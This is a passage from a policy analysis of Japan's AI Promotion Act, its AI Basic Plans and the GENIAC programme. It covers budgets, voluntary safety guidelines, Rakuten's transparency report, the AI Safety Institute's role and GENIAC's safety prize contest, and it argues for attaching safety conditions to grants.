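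The government's reason for this emphasis is the shortage of workers. Cabinet Office slides from July 2026 put the fall in the working-age population outside Tokyo at about 15 million over 30 years. They also give an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could cut working hours by 17.2 per cent on average, equivalent to about 12 million workers. An estimate like this depends heavily on how quickly companies adopt the technology, and slow adoption is one of the problems the plan is meant to solve.

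The second plan also includes projections of public and private investment up to fiscal 2040: 23.1 trillion yen for vertical AI, 10.5 trillion for physical AI (especially robots), and 68 trillion for the semiconductors they need. These figures appear in a footnote and don't commit the government to paying any particular share.

Actual spending is much more concentrated. The Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, a summary of the fiscal 2026 budget that groups AI spending under the plan's policies, lists a total of 502.7 billion yen, up from 196.9 billion the year before. Noetra's project accounts for 77 per cent of it. Without that project, the total would have fallen to 115.4 billion yen. Comparisons between years are rough because the government also spends through supplementary budgets, and the one for fiscal 2025 provided another 438 billion yen for AI.

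GENIAC was already moving towards specialised models and robots in cycle 2, before the Act existed, so the plans did not start this shift. METI and NEDO had also selected the cycle 4 projects by the time the second plan appeared. The first plan may have encouraged METI to continue, but given the timing, it seems more likely that the Cabinet adopted an approach METI was already trying. The plans could have more influence on later cycles, because METI now has to fit those cycles into a strategy that every minister has approved.

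### Should Japan have put promotion first?

The main argument for a law that promotes AI is that Japan has been slow to use it. In its 2024 paper, the Council cited a PwC survey in which 54 per cent of Japanese companies were using generative AI or planned to, compared with 92 per cent of American ones. New prohibitions might have made cautious companies wait longer. The Council pointed out in 2023 that existing laws against fraud, defamation and other offences cover many harms from AI. The government can also revise a plan much faster than the Diet can amend a law, and it replaced the first plan after less than seven months.

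Japan's policy of putting promotion first still allows binding rules in other laws. In the first plan, the government promised to seek an early change to the privacy law, and the Diet has since passed it as Act No. 56 of 2026. A company won't need people's consent to give their personal data to another company if the data is used solely for AI development or similar work that counts as compiling statistics. The law also introduces penalties for breaking the conditions. The change could matter more than anything in the AI Promotion Act to a GENIAC developer that needs records from hospitals or shops.

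The case against the Act is that it requires too little of companies and the government. Companies must cooperate but face no penalty if they don't, and the government must promote AI but doesn't have to achieve any particular result. The Headquarters is supposed to set benchmarks and monitor progress, but neither plan has a numerical target for the quality or use of Japanese models, so it is hard to tell whether the policy is working, even as a way to promote AI.

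The Headquarters also has to promote AI and coordinate the response to its risks. This makes it easier to consider both together, but no independent body has the job of objecting when ministers are more enthusiastic about AI than the evidence justifies. In the second plan, the government promises to keep reviewing the Act as more capable AI creates more serious risks.

For GENIAC, the Act's most important omission is a higher standard for developers who receive public money. In 2023 the Council wanted the government to ask more of them on transparency, reliability and the handling of risks. But Article 7 of the Act puts the same general duty on a company training a foundation model with a state grant as on a shop that uses a chatbot to answer customers. METI and NEDO could set a higher standard through GENIAC's grant conditions without waiting for the Diet to amend the Act.

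## Which safety rules and tests reach models built with GENIAC support?

Japan's AI guidelines apply to companies with GENIAC grants as they do to any other developer, and almost everything in them is voluntary. The guidelines follow an international agreement that Japan led. The AI Promotion Act requires the government to keep its guidelines in line with such agreements, but it does not require companies to follow the guidelines. Most binding rules come from other laws, such as those on privacy, copyright and medical devices, which apply no matter who paid for the model.

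### From the G7 to a Japanese developer

The G7 countries started the Hiroshima AI Process at their May 2023 summit, under Japan's presidency. By December they had agreed on guiding principles for everyone who works with AI and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced systems. The code covers security, testing for risks before and after release, and public reporting of what a system can and can't do. Many GENIAC models, such as one that ranks search results, may not be advanced enough for the code to apply.

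Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and METI turned the principles into advice for companies in their *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026). The current version, 1.2, is dated 31 March 2026. The first version, from April 2024, merged three older sets of guidelines. The ministries describe the guidelines as "non-binding soft law". They want developers to use suitable training data, check for bias, protect their systems from attack and keep records of how they trained a model.

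Version 1.2 of the guidelines counts later training, such as adding specialist knowledge to a model, as part of a developer's work. A GENIAC company that adapts Alibaba's Qwen therefore can't treat safety as Alibaba's job alone. The ministries also advise companies to tell customers and other affected people, within reason, which underlying model they used. Two weeks before the date of this version, Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 without naming a base model. Rakuten could still follow the advice, but it faces no penalty under the guidelines if it doesn't.

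Article 13 of the Act added a higher-level guideline by requiring the government to write guidelines that follow international norms. Under Article 17, the government must also help shape those norms. The AI Strategic Headquarters adopted the guideline on 19 December 2025 at a ten-minute meeting, where it also approved the draft of the first AI Basic Plan, according to Cabinet Office minutes.

The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025) recommends that each organisation choose measures that suit its size, its role and the risks of its AI, and sets no single standard. Developers should reduce false or harmful output, tell users about a system's limits and look for ways that criminals could misuse it. The Headquarters calls it "desirable" to combine internal tests with independent ones, using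 methods such as red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A footnote cites the Hiroshima code as an example of a norm that developers should use.

The Japan Association of New Economy (2025), a business federation led by Rakuten's chief executive, Hiroshi Mikitani, endorsed this voluntary approach in its comments on the draft. It objected to the consultation period of about a week and asked for about a month, arguing that a voluntary system needs industry's cooperation.

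A GENIAC developer that wants to sell to the government may have to meet standards that are optional elsewhere, because a ministry can put its requirements into a contract. Since May 2025, officials buying generative AI have also had a separate guideline on which risks to consider.

### What Article 16 allows

Under Article 16 of the Act, the government studies trends in AI, analyses cases in which improper use has harmed people's rights, and considers how to respond. It then gives companies and others guidance, advice and information, or takes "other necessary measures". Some commentary says the article lets the government name companies that misuse AI, but the English text from Japanese Law Translation doesn't mention naming anyone.

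The government might argue that publishing a company's name falls under that last phrase or counts as providing information, but that would be an interpretation of broad wording. The article gives officials no explicit power to search a company's offices or order it to withdraw a model.

Article 7 of the AI Promotion Act requires companies to cooperate, while Article 6 only requires universities and other research institutes to try. A GENIAC company that ignored official advice would therefore have a weak legal position, but it would face no penalty and would probably worry more about its next grant application.

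In the first AI Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office singled out deepfakes and other malicious uses of AI for study under Article 16. In the second, it promised to make these studies more agile. This could help the government spot a problem with a released model sooner, but it doesn't provide for checking models before release.

### What Rakuten reported

The Hiroshima process also has a reporting framework, which the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has hosted since February 2025. Organisations that take part answer questions about how they manage AI risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. The Headquarters says that reporting could raise a company's value and give it a competitive advantage. Few companies seem convinced, as the number of organisations taking part rose only from 24 in December 2025 to 25 in March 2026.

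Nine of the 25 that had reported were Japanese companies, according to the *AI Guidelines for Business*, which do not name them. METI selected twenty companies in GENIAC's second cycle alone, so most GENIAC developers had not reported by then.

Rakuten said in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published in April, that it sorts risks into categories based on Japanese and international standards. A specialist department tests models and systems for safety and security, and a quality-control department checks them again before release. Rakuten finished risk assessments for 48 uses of AI between January and March 2025. It filters personal data and harmful content out of training data, and checks user inputs to generative models and the models' outputs.

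These answers describe a sensible process but give outsiders little evidence that it works. The report contains no test results or failure rates for Rakuten's models. Rakuten answered "N/A" when asked how it shares risk evaluation results with other organisations and the public, and "No" when asked whether it labels or watermarks AI-generated content. It discloses its training data sources only where the law requires it, with an exception for trade secrets.

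The report names two earlier models, Rakuten AI 7B and Rakuten AI 2.0. It doesn't cover Rakuten AI 3.0, because METI and NEDO selected that project three months after the report came out. Some of the procedures it describes may well have applied to the later model. For instance, Rakuten says it uses other companies' generative models only if they meet its security requirements. Rakuten doesn't explain what those requirements are, though they would be useful to know for a model that probably started from DeepSeek's weights.

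The OECD is now piloting a second version of the framework. Asking companies for a separate entry on each major model would help, because customers about to download a model can learn little about it from a company's general procedures.

### The AI Safety Institute

The Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI) is the closest thing Japan has to a public tester of AI models. The government set it up in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a state agency under METI. Ten ministries and other government bodies, along with five research organisations, work with it, as Tsuruoka explains in METI's slides.

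AISI studies how to evaluate AI safety, drafts standards and works with similar institutes abroad. It has published a guide to what evaluators should look for and a guide to red teaming. GENIAC developers can use both, and Rakuten says it exchanges information with AISI about AI risks. But AISI doesn't license models, and the Act doesn't require developers to get AISI's approval before release.

METI, which sets GENIAC's policy, also supports AISI's technical work, partly through the state research institute AIST. AIST's researchers are developing software and data for testing training data, models and finished AI systems. They are also working on robots that can cooperate around people without injuring them, and on robots that stay safe after losing contact with a human operator. SB Intuitions' factory robots would be vulnerable to a lost connection because they will depend on remote help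 when a task is about to fail.

In the first AI Basic Plan, the government promised to roughly double AISI's staff immediately. Its benchmark was Britain's AI Security Institute, which had about 200 people and an initial budget of about £100 million. The plan doesn't give AISI's starting headcount, so readers can't work out the target from it. The second plan calls for more technical staff but sets no number.

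The second plan gives AISI a much wider job. The institute should evaluate the most capable AI models for threats to national security, assess how well models can carry out or defend against cyberattacks, and collect reports of vulnerabilities and accidents. The government also wants AISI's findings to lead to changes in ministries' rules and guidelines. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party had gone further in December 2025, proposing that leading developers around the world commission AISI to evaluate their models before release.

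Most of this work will involve foreign models, because the most capable ones are foreign. AISI would be right to spend less time on GENIAC's models, few of which are likely to be capable of serious cyberattacks. The risks of GENIAC's models are more specific, such as a missed warning during an operation or a robot that grips too hard. AISI's planned tests in health care and robotics are more relevant to these models than its work on frontier models.

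### A prize for reducing AI risks

GENIAC has also paid for safety work directly, through one theme of its first prize contest. Entrants had to identify a risk from generative AI and develop a technique to reduce it. METI and NEDO set aside about 220 million yen for this theme, more than a quarter of the contest's total, according to their overview, *GENIACｰPRIZE（NEDO懸賞金活用型プログラム）の概要*. Only Japanese companies, universities and similar bodies could enter, but they could build on foreign models.

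According to NEDO's call for entries, the judging had two stages. In the optional trial round, entrants demonstrated a prototype. For the final, they had to measure how well their technique worked, explain its remaining weaknesses and let the judges either try it or direct a demonstration. The judges assessed the test method as well as the result, and gave credit for publishing the work. The call lists eight judges, including a researcher from AISI and three people from national research institutes.

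Eight entries won in the trial round. Seven earned 5 million yen each, and the eighth received nothing because the company chose not to enter the final. NEDO's *「GENIAC-PRIZE」受賞者一覧*, the official list of winners, gives these results for the final:

| Award | Winner | Prize (million yen) | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | NTT West | 70 | Proof of where voices and other AI content came from |
| Second | NTT Docomo Business | 50 | Japanese-language filter for what goes into and comes out of a model |
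| Third | Trend Micro | 30 | Protection against AI agents misusing software tools |
| Special | Another Star | 10 | Open-source platform for connecting AI agents securely |
| Special | IPconnect | 10 | Check for copyright and reputational risks in generated images |
| Special | Layer8 | 10 | Benchmark for AI-driven cyberattacks, with an automatic defence |

The judges could withhold prizes from weak entries. They appear to have done so in the theme on government examination work, where the winners' list shows no first, second or third place, although NEDO's *GENIAC PRIZE* (2026) advertised a top prize of 100 million yen. All the safety prizes were awarded, which is a fairly good sign of the quality of those entries.

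NTT West's system records the links between an original recording, the AI model trained on it and the synthetic voice that the model produces, so a performer can show which versions are authorised. In its summary on METI and NEDO's prize site, the company reports that the system detected every altered file with no false alarms. This is a modest result, because a good cryptographic record should reveal any change to a file. Unregistered voice clones are a harder problem. The system could show that such a clone lacks authorisation, but only if listeners or online platforms check.

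GENIAC's model developers are free to adopt these useful tools, but the contest didn't test the models that GENIAC had already subsidised, and the second contest dropped safety as a subject. NEDO's flyer for it, *GENIAC-PRIZE 2026* (2026), lists no prize money for safety, though safety can still matter to an entry.

### Should grants carry safety conditions?

METI and NEDO could have more influence by attaching safety conditions to GENIAC's compute grants. Tsuruoka's one-slide summary of the terms for the first three cycles includes no requirement to follow the AI guidelines or submit a model to AISI before release, though the full grant terms may contain one.

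Under the rules for its 2026 contest, NEDO can cancel a prize and demand the money back if the winner broke the law, made false statements in the entry or infringed someone else's rights. These are ordinary conditions to guard against fraud and illegality, and a company could meet all of them with a model that nobody had tested properly.

Several arguments support keeping safety measures voluntary. In the *AI Guidelines for Business*, the two ministries argue that legislation lags behind technology and that detailed obligations could discourage innovation. The variety of GENIAC projects also makes common requirements harder to set, because a test for a shopping search engine would show almost nothing about the safety of a factory robot. Startups often have only about six months of subsidised compute, and waiting for an official test could take up much of that time. A competitor that adapted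 a free foreign model without a grant would not face this delay.

These are good arguments against one compulsory test for every model, but much weaker ones against grant conditions in general. METI can revise grant terms every cycle to keep up with the technology, and a company that dislikes the terms can turn down the money. GENIAC already requires grantees to publish some of their know-how, so requiring them to include what they learned about their model's failures would be a small step. The need is greatest for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

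The best approach would probably be to set a few conditions that depend on how the model is used. Every grantee could name its base model, publish the results of relevant safety tests and list known failures. Models that control machines or inform medical decisions could also need an independent test, and NEDO could count the cost as part of the project. Sending every model to AISI would be a mistake while the government thinks the institute needs many more people.
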